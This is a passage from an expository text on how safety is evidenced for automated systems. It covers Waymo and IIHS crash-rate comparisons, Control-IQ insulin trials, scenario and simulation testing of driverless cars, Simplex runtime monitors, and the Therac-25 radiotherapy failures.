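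People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. Its 95% confidence intervals cover chance variation in the crash counts but not the uncertainty in the 32% estimate, which Waymo says is hard to calculate.

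Waymo's own researchers did this work. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, but the mileage comes only from Waymo.

### An outside comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Teoh and Kidd had some familiarity with Waymo's approach, having helped write a methods checklist with people who wrote Waymo's studies. But the three researchers handled the reporting problem differently. They read the written account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, instead of adding estimated crashes to the human side.

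The researchers judged 159 of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, based on only 14 crashes.

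The two studies agree that Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers, but they disagree about how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about five times the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Some of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Some comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives. The studies also cover different periods. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for the city, while the IIHS rates imply about 76%. For reportable crashes of all kinds, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. The finding that Waymo crashes less often therefore looks solid, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

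Results for a single city or type of crash can be unreliable because they are based on so few crashes. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but it had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to well over three times that rate. Waymo's newer and larger dataset has 9 cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

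Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones, though the confidence interval barely includes no difference. This estimate runs against the worry that cautious braking gets a car hit from behind. In Waymo's own data, front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

### Objections to the comparison

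About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues accept that this biases the injury comparison in Waymo's favour. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not someone is on board. This is a fairly good answer, because crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

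Another objection is that beating the average driver is a lower bar than matching the "competent and careful" driver of the UN rules. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than drivers of recent-model cars, a group that has better safety equipment but still includes drunk drivers.

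*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a US insurers' association, is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

Waymo also pools the miles from every software version it has run without a driver, because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. The comparison therefore reflects an average of past software, weighted towards recent years, when most of the driving happened.

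None of this applies to other companies. Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other operators' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method covers every company that files crash reports, but it can't be used to tell whether any of them crashes often.

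### Can the record speak to deaths yet?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it doesn't publish as a separate category.

In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars through 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the 1.09 above mainly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash and covers only city streets. At that rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore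 weak evidence that the driverless cars were safer than human drivers.

Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would give about six fatal crashes. A count of zero or one would then be some evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, since a fleet no safer than they are would have so few only about 2% of the time. However, the rate differs between cities, and the calculation needs a count of fatal crashes, which Waymo's comparison doesn't list separately.

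For now, conclusions about deaths have to be inferred from injuries, which is a reasonable approach. Waymo points out that its cars don't speed, that they have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and that it requires passengers to wear seat belts, all of which address the leading causes of fatal crashes. The company has also replayed human drivers' fatal crashes in simulation, a method the next section covers.

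The weakness is that some kinds of crash have fallen less than others. In Waymo's data, there were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could be chance. Head-on crashes are often severe. If many deaths come from the kinds of crash that automation prevents least, deaths will fall by less than injuries.

A driverless car may also hurt people in ways that human drivers rarely do. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A low rate of ordinary injury crashes is very weak evidence of how a car will behave in the seconds after a collision like that.

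### Time in range

The usual substitute measure for insulin controllers is time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The sensor takes readings around the clock, so each patient supplies thousands of them and even a small trial can measure a change precisely.

The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, ran for six months at seven American university centres. Researchers randomly assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump with a glucose sensor but no automated control. The patients were 14 to 71 years old, and everyone knew which device they had. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. Patients with Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL.

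The planners calculated that 123 patients would be enough to detect a benefit, but enrolled 168 so that regulators could assess safety better. This was still a very small number for studying rare harms. The Control-IQ group contributed about 56 patient-years (112 people for half a year each). No one had severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that a person needs someone else's help), but by the 3/r formula this only rules out rates above about 5 per 100 patient-years. One Control-IQ patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin. One case in 56 patient-years is compatible with a true rate from 0.05 to 10 per 100 patient-years.

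In March 2019 the researchers suspended the trial's software because an error could wrongly stop insulin for several hours, or give an unneeded dose when delivery resumed. The error did not seriously affect anyone. Thirty-three patients went without automated control for up to four weeks while they waited for a corrected version. The group's time in range still improved, so a good average evidently does not rule out a dangerous fault.

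### What larger numbers showed

Later data confirmed the benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pools seven randomized trials, finds an 11.75-point gain in time in range, close to the original result. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, followed 9,451 users through their uploaded data and found that the typical user had automation running 94% of the time. The sample included only people with more than twelve months of use, so it left out anyone who gave up early. Both researchers work at the University of Virginia, where the technology originated.

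*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of automated insulin systems with pumps that lack automated control. The study covered nearly 14,000 people aged 2 to 20, according to the German Center for Diabetes Research's *Comparison of Hybrid Closed Loop and Open Loop Systems*. Users of automated systems had better glucose control and fewer hypoglycaemic comas, with no significant difference in severe hypoglycaemia overall, but they had more ketoacidosis. The increase was greatest among those whose long-term glucose was already high. Their rate was 3.4 times that of similar patients without automation (interval 1.7 to 7.0).

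So the substitute measure improved while one of the severe harms got worse. A plausible reason is that a pump holds only fast-acting insulin, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours if the thin tube under the skin blocks or falls out, and a few bad hours hardly change a month's time in range. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, an August 2026 review of randomized trials, notes that ketoacidosis in the trials was consistently attributed to failed infusion sets or to patients not using the device as instructed, and not to the algorithm, though for the patient the tube is part of the system.

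Automation may not be the cause of the increase. The Karges study was not randomized, and doctors may have given automated systems to young people who were already struggling. The review *Severe Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* reports that an American study of 3,157 Control-IQ users found lower rates of adverse events, including ketoacidosis.

The randomized trials don't settle whether automated insulin delivery raises the risk of ketoacidosis. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 analysis, counts eight cases among 519 young people, seven of them with automated delivery, and reports a rate 2.24 times as high as without it (interval 1.13 to 4.42). That interval looks far too narrow. With seven cases against one, an ordinary calculation gives a range from well below 1 to well above 10, so these trials are compatible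 with a large increase or with none.

### Evidence that only release can produce

The Control-IQ trial finished before the product went on sale, so its results could have kept the product off the market. It was a good test of benefit and of common harms. The data on ketoacidosis came from thousands of people already using automated systems, and no trial of realistic size would have produced them.

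Showing that a car is safe depends even more on releasing it first. By the end of 2022, Waymo had driven only about 0.9 million miles without a human driver, going by the yearly figures in Teoh and colleagues. Even for injury crashes, the most common outcome in the table, that is barely enough to rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers, and only if no injuries occurred. Waymo had driven many more miles with a safety driver on board, but safety drivers are there to prevent the crashes that the calculation counts. Waymo describes the crash comparison as validation after deployment, not as its grounds for releasing a version.

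There is an argument for releasing driverless cars before they are proven safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released while still imperfect might improve sooner and so save more lives overall, though a backlash after an early crash could also stop the industry. Requiring proof about deaths before release would also make that proof impossible to get. However, unlike the patients in the Control-IQ trial, pedestrians in Phoenix did not give informed consent.

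Data from the road can still determine whether a company takes the next step, such as entering a new city or running a much larger fleet. Someone would have to decide in advance which crash rate would stop the expansion, and have the power to stop it. Enough data would also have to arrive in time. At its present rate, Waymo would expect fewer than one injury crash in its first million miles in a new city, so even a doubled risk there could easily go unnoticed for a while.

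American regulators don't yet have the data to run such a gate. Companies must report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read every account by hand, a process they call unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system can't support continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion. The researchers want every company to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

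## Finding and testing rare situations before release

An edge case is a rare or unusual situation in which a system may fail even though it handles common ones well. For example, a child might run out from behind a van in heavy rain. A fleet may drive for years before one of its cars encounters this, so developers set up such situations themselves, mostly in simulation and partly on test tracks, to find out beforehand whether the car will brake. Scenario-based testing is an organised way of looking for edge cases. Researchers in the German project PEGASUS developed a version of it because proving safety by distance driven was impractical, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

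### From operating conditions to a test

The tester starts by describing the operating conditions in detail, including speeds, light and traffic. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this description narrows the search, because the tester can set aside scenarios the car should never meet.

The tester then lists the other actors and what each might do. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles include a starting list of events, including a vehicle ahead slowing down, stopping or swerving out of the lane, an animal wandering into the road, and a shopping cart rolling into it. For each event, the tester writes down acceptable responses, such as yielding or stopping.

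A scenario combines actors, events and surroundings. The Commission sorts scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (edge cases, or conditions such as low sun dazzling a camera) and failure (a part has stopped working). Each starts as a general description, such as "a pedestrian crosses from behind a parked vehicle". The tester turns the unspecified details into adjustable parameters, chooses a range for each, and picks values to run. The maker has to support its ranges with evidence such as crash data. For critical scenarios, the Commission tells makers to go beyond the values already recorded in databases, since the worst recorded case is unlikely to be the worst possible.

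Turning a list of conditions into concrete tests is the least orderly part of the process. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, call this step unstructured and describe its completeness as theoretical. A tester who reads "rain" on a list doesn't know how heavy the rain should be, or whether there should be drops on the camera lens.

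After each run, the tester scores the result. Schäfer and Cichon score only whether the car crashed or stopped safely. Impact speed and closest distance are more informative, since a car that stops a hand's width from a child passes the simple test. Needless braking also counts against the car. In one of the Commission's tests, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, like a manhole lid or a small branch.

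### A pedestrian behind a van

The table gives illustrative, fairly coarse values for a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

| Parameter | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car, 20 to 60 km/h in steps of 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Distance ahead at which the pedestrian appears, 5 to 50 m in steps of 5 | 10 | 90 |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 4 | 360 |
| Sideways gap between van and car | 4 | 1,440 |
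| Kind of pedestrian (child, adult, wheelchair user and so on) | 5 | 7,200 |
| Light | 5 | 36,000 |
| Weather | 4 | 144,000 |
| Other traffic | 4 | 576,000 |

Running every combination on a test track, day and night, would take about 11 years at ten minutes a run. A thousand processors could simulate them all in about an hour and a half if each run takes ten seconds. But adding six more parameters with four values each, such as dirt on the camera and the slope of the road, would raise the total to 2.4 billion runs for a scene with only one pedestrian and one van, and the same processors would need nine months.

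Many of these runs would be a waste of time because physics settles the outcome. For vehicles that cut in and pedestrians who may start to cross, the Commission gives a minimum warning time above which the car must avoid the collision:

t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking strength (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds), and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full strength (0.3 seconds). At 50 km/h the formula gives 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. The car can easily stop for a pedestrian who appears 50 metres ahead, but it will hit one who appears 5 metres ahead whatever the software does. The most informative tests place the pedestrian close to 20 metres ahead, where a small delay determines whether the car hits them.

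For pedestrians hidden until the last moment, the Commission requires only that the car reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car would still hit them at about 39 km/h with the braking assumed above. A car travelling at 30 km/h would stop in about 8 metres. So this test partly checks whether the car slows down before it passes a van that someone could be standing behind.

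Testers can also save runs by choosing values so that every pair of values occurs together in at least one run. In the example this takes at least 90 runs (ten distances times nine speeds) and probably not many more. These runs would catch a fault that occurs only when it is dark and raining, but could miss one that also requires a child to be present. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* repeats a long-standing complaint that such methods give testers no systematic way to determine how much coverage is meaningful.

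### Recording what remains uncovered

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which tests include the conditions, behaviours and hazards that could occur within the operating conditions. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) separates coverage of scenarios, of situations and of written requirements. For example, a maker can test every written requirement but test most of them only in daylight.

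*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tracks how often a component fails in each situation and how much evidence there is for that situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night combine to give eight situations. In its simplest form, the uncertainty measure is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations in a situation. Uncertainty is 1 with no tests, 0.1 after 18 tests and 0.01 after 198. It measures missing evidence, so a component that fails every time can also have low uncertainty.

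They tried the method on a learned detector of people and other road users. Tracking each situation separately exposed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. It is hard to choose how finely to divide conditions into situations. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, most of which will have hardly any data. A coarser division puts drizzle and a downpour in the same category.

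### Where the hard cases come from

Crash records are an obvious source of rare situations. In 2021 Waymo's researchers published reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in which they simulated their software in place of the drivers involved. In the 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash. In the other 39, where it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The first result is less impressive than it looks, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights won't start most of these crashes. Human crash records also leave out mistakes that humans rarely make, such as driving on with a pedestrian trapped underneath, as the Cruise car did.

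Logs of human interventions help engineers find some rare situations before release. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can replay the moment in simulation to see what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo did this in a 2020 report on a little over 6 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area. Of the 47 collisions and other contacts it counted, 29 happened only in the replays. Safety drivers only take over after noticing something, so these logs contain little information about dangers that neither the driver nor the car saw.

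Developers can also have software search for failures. The program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a crash, changes the parameters to bring it closer, and repeats. For the van, it might find within a few dozen runs that the car fails at dusk when a child appears 23 metres ahead. In 2018 Koren and colleagues used one such method, adaptive stress testing, on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The method looks for the most likely route to a crash, because otherwise a search tends to return absurd ones, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car. Searches are also good at finding bugs in the simulator, so somebody has to look at the results.

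### Making danger common, then correcting for it

A search finds failures but doesn't show how often they would happen on the road. Importance sampling does. The tester makes dangerous events far more common in simulation than in life, then gives each result a weight that corrects for the exaggeration:

p ≈ (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here p is the real chance of a crash, N is the number of runs, and xᵢ is the situation in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if that run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. f(xᵢ) is how likely the situation is on real roads, and g(xᵢ) is how likely the tester made it in the test runs.

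Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one in 100,000 passes of a parked van, and the tester makes it happen in half of 10,000 runs. Each run where the pedestrian steps out gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 50 of them end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or one crash in 10 million passes. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 500 million runs to see 50 crashes.

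In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at safety-critical moments. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The correction is accurate only if f is. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester assumed, the true risk is ten times the estimate. The estimate can also be badly wrong if the tester exaggerates the wrong danger. The runs in which nobody steps out have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them, perhaps because the car swerved at a shadow, would raise the estimate about 2,000-fold. If no such crash occurs in 5,000 runs, the estimate will look precise but leave out the main risk.

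### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, testers disrupt the system's inputs or parts, such as by blanking out a camera, delaying the lidar, or corrupting a value in memory. They then check that the system detects the fault and switches to its fallback. EU approval tests allow the authority to induce errors like these and to test the car at the limits of its operating conditions.

A frozen camera is harder to detect than a dead one because it keeps sending a sharp, plausible picture of an empty road. Small errors can be even worse. A lidar that has shifted by one degree in its mount places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side, enough to make a parked car outside the lane appear inside it, or the reverse. Combinations of faults multiply just as scenarios do, but the Commission's summary form for approval results has a heading only for tests with a "single failure".

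### Running a new version silently

A developer can also test new software on real roads without letting it drive. This is often called shadow mode. The new version receives the same sensor data as the version in control and computes what it would do, but it isn't connected to the steering or brakes. Engineers then examine the moments when the two versions produced different decisions. The new version is tested in real situations as often as they occur, and it can't hurt anyone. Herd and colleagues treat such runs as a source of evidence for their per-situation accounts.

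Silent running works well for testing perception. If the new version failed to detect a cyclist, the recording shows the error, provided that a person or program has labelled the cyclist. It works less well for testing driving decisions. If the new version would have pulled out to pass a bus but the version in control waited behind it, the recording no longer matches the drive the new version would have produced. Nobody knows how the oncoming traffic would have reacted, so the developer has to continue the scene in a simulator. Silent running also misses any mistake that both versions make, because they don't disagree.

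Insulin controllers have the same problem. A new algorithm can calculate doses, without delivering them, from a wearer's real glucose readings, but those readings reflect the doses that the old algorithm gave.

### How far to trust the simulator

Most of these methods rely on simulation at some point. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer can't get approval with simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and it chooses the combinations of speeds, targets and road shapes.

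The Commission also sets out how a maker should show that its virtual tools are credible. The maker checks the code for numerical errors, works out which inputs affect the results most, and runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. It then compares measures such as the detection rate, the car's speed over time and the moment braking starts against tolerances it has justified for the test's purpose. It must add a safety margin to cover any remaining uncertainty. The maker records all of this in a "simulation handbook", and must be able to rerun exactly any simulation that uses randomness, so that engineers can reproduce a failure.

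The UN rules likewise require credible virtual tools, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers how to assess them. ISO's standard for virtual test environments is in its final drafting stage, but it doesn't cover validating individual models, such as one that simulates a camera. A maker would have to show separately that those models are accurate.

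A small error in one of those models can make a simulation miss a crash. In simulation, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops a metre and a half short of the pedestrian who appears 21 metres ahead. If the real camera takes 0.2 seconds longer to detect the pedestrian, the car travels almost 3 metres further before it brakes, and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. If the delay only occurs at dusk, a comparison averaged over all conditions may well stay within its tolerance. The comparison therefore needs to include the conditions in which the simulator is likely to be wrong, which tend to be awkward to stage on a track.

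### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers traditionally built simulated streets by hand, but newer simulators learn from recorded drives. UniSim, which researchers at the self-driving truck company Waabi presented in 2023, turns one recording into a scene that developers can edit. They can add or remove cars, and the simulator produces the camera and lidar data that the vehicle would then receive. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can generate camera and lidar data for events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado.

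These simulators probably narrow the visual gap a lot, but they have been trained on few examples of the rare events that testers most want. A generated tornado can look convincing, although nobody has compared its flying debris with real lidar data. Simulated behaviour has a similar problem. In a public contest that Waymo started in 2023, simulated road users score well if their movements statistically resemble recorded ones. Most recorded movement is ordinary, so a simulator could score well and still simulate a frightened pedestrian incorrectly.

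If a company trains its driving model and its simulator on the same recordings, both may lack the same rare situations, and the car will pass tests that contain only familiar ones. Keeping some recorded near misses out of the simulator's training data and checking whether it can reproduce them would test the simulator more fairly than judging whether its images look real.

### Virtual patients

In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of insulin controllers. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which models how the body handles glucose and insulin, the errors a sensor makes, and an insulin pump delivering small separate doses under the skin.

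The simulator's virtual patients are sets of numbers, such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. The developers drew 300 of them, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. The tester connects a controller, chooses meals, and observes the effect on glucose. Simulating one day for one patient takes under 2 seconds, *Diabetes Technology* reports, so simulating a day for all 300 takes under ten minutes.

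*Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out that tests of individual functions can't show how an algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism. A controller may calculate every dose exactly as its code specifies and still give too much insulin, because the dose from an hour ago hasn't finished working.

Testers can also do things to virtual patients that would be unethical with real ones. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists problems that researchers simulate in another simulator, from Cambridge University: lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures, unannounced meals, and wrong carbohydrate estimates. For example, a person who tells the pump about 90 grams of carbohydrate but eats only 45 gets roughly twice the insulin the meal needs.

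What the Virginia and Padova model leaves out has changed with each version:

- The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia. In 2013 its developers made insulin act differently at low glucose and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose again, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat and colleagues, 2019).
- In both of those versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. The 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains.
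- The simulator does not represent exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Exercise can lower glucose quickly, so this is a serious omission. Resalat and colleagues built a different simulator that includes it, using data from 20 patients.

When a controller passes in the simulator, readers therefore need to know which version was used. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from January 2026, tests a partly learned controller on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, a free program. According to its documentation, Simglucose reproduces the 2008 version, which underestimated hypoglycaemia. Simulator errors matter more for a learned controller than for a conventional one, because training in a simulator can teach the controller to rely on them.

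No version of the simulator would have helped much with the ketoacidosis described in the previous section. The model tracks glucose and insulin, and it includes a patient forgetting to change a blocked tube only if the tester writes that into the scenario. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people. The simulator is mainly used to rule out bad controllers before anyone wears one, much as animal trials were.

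### The situation nobody listed

The standard objection to this kind of testing is that testers can only test what they think of. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation and asks that tests cover the essential ones, which leaves open how much the tests miss.

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next odd event will be of a type they haven't seen, using a method I. J. Good published in 1953 that built on an idea of Alan Turing's. If they have sorted N observed events into types, and n₁ of those types have occurred exactly once, the chance is about n₁/N. For example, if a fleet has logged 20,000 odd events and 60 types have occurred once, the chance is about 0.3%. If the fleet logs 1,000 odd events a day, engineers should expect about three from unseen types the next day.

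If this rate is still high, the developer has a good reason to delay release. A low rate is a weaker reason to go ahead, because it depends on how finely the engineers sort events and holds only while the fleet stays in similar places. It also doesn't measure whether the next new type of event will be minor or as dangerous as a collapsed bridge. Events that the car didn't register as odd may be missing from the log.

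The other approach is to limit the conditions the system has to handle. Schäfer and Cichon divide the operating conditions into very narrow pieces and validate them one at a time. Automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, is a commercial example. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps its speed at 30 km/h and removes the limit of 1,500 vehicles a year that had applied to each type. In return, the car must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path in the direction of travel, whereas the general rules only require a car to slow down for a hidden pedestrian. The tests put a small object in eight set places, including behind a curve and just past the bottom of a ramp.

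The weak point is the size of that object, which the regulation bases on the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, as specified by the maker. Read literally, a system that can't detect a crawling toddler is tested with something bigger, unless the authority uses its power to ask for more.

Limiting a car to narrow operating conditions also doesn't prevent strange events, since a mattress can fall off a roof rack in a car park too. The UN rules may partly allow for this. Under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), an authority could also test a car at the edge of its operating conditions or outside them, where the right response is usually to stop safely.

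Familiar situations can cause failures too. Waymo had to recall its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses, a situation that anyone listing test scenarios for American roads would include. In the EU, makers that modify a system to fix a newly identified and significant safety problem must report the change within a month and describe any scenario they had not anticipated. The authorities share these reports with one another, but the reporting rules don't provide for sharing them with other makers, who may have missed the same scenario.

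## Software limits between the AI and the brake, motor or pump

Testing before release never covers every situation, so some checks have to work while the car is driving or the pump is running. A runtime monitor can block a command that would leave the car too little room to stop, even if the obstacle is one the designers didn't anticipate, such as a mattress that has fallen off a roof rack. The monitor doesn't depend on how the main software chose the command, but it needs an exact limit, a safer action to substitute, and correct information about what is ahead.

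### A capable controller and a simple one

The usual arrangement is called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems. A capable controller, which may be a learned model, does the normal work, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, stands by. A switch checks each command before it reaches the actuator and hands control to the simple controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't have to do the same job. For example, a driverless car's backup might only be able to stop the car.

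The switch has to act before anything goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. If s is the present state, u the proposed command, and f(s, u) the state one time step later, the switch lets u through only if f(s, u) is inside that region.

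*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to a small simulated rover whose backup starts by braking as hard as it can. At speed v with braking a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 0.2 metres at its top speed of 0.8 m/s with braking of 1.6 m/s². The designers add 0.2 metres of clearance and another centimetre for anything that sticks out between two sensors. At top speed, the backup must therefore take over before the nearest obstacle is within 0.41 metres.

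The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is farther than the distance at which it loses control. Without that gap, control could switch back and forth many times a second, and this can make two controllers unstable together even if each is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore sets a minimum time before control can return.

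The capable controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's path and the maneuvers it could still perform, but none on the pilot. Because a monitor like this doesn't depend on how the controller works, engineers don't have to verify it again each time they change the controller.

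Calculating the recoverable region is difficult. Engineers can do it in advance, which keeps the check fast but tends to make it overcautious, or the processor can do more of it during operation, which may take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check a proposed sequence of commands during operation and use a stored safe sequence if time runs out. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that with such checks even the backup doesn't need to be verified in advance, so it can be a neural network too.

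A controller trained behind a safety filter may be unsafe without it. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a pendulum. In one version, the program replaced every unsafe command with a safe one and trained on the replacement. The finished networks gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. When the program penalised unsafe commands instead, the finished networks gave none.

The Simplex guarantee also has limits. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, according to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017). *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, explains that a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, which makes the calculated recoverable region wrong. A car with worn brakes, for example, may leave its real recoverable region well before the switch acts. A monitor can be trusted only if its check is sufficient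 and faults in the main software cannot affect it, a condition that *Certified Control* (2021) describes in terms of isolation.

### The Therac-25

The best-known failure of isolation involved the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that ran conventional software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, some of whom died of their injuries.

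The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable had to move into place first. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient directly. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this whatever the computer did. The manufacturer, AECL, left these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it adapted from earlier machines.

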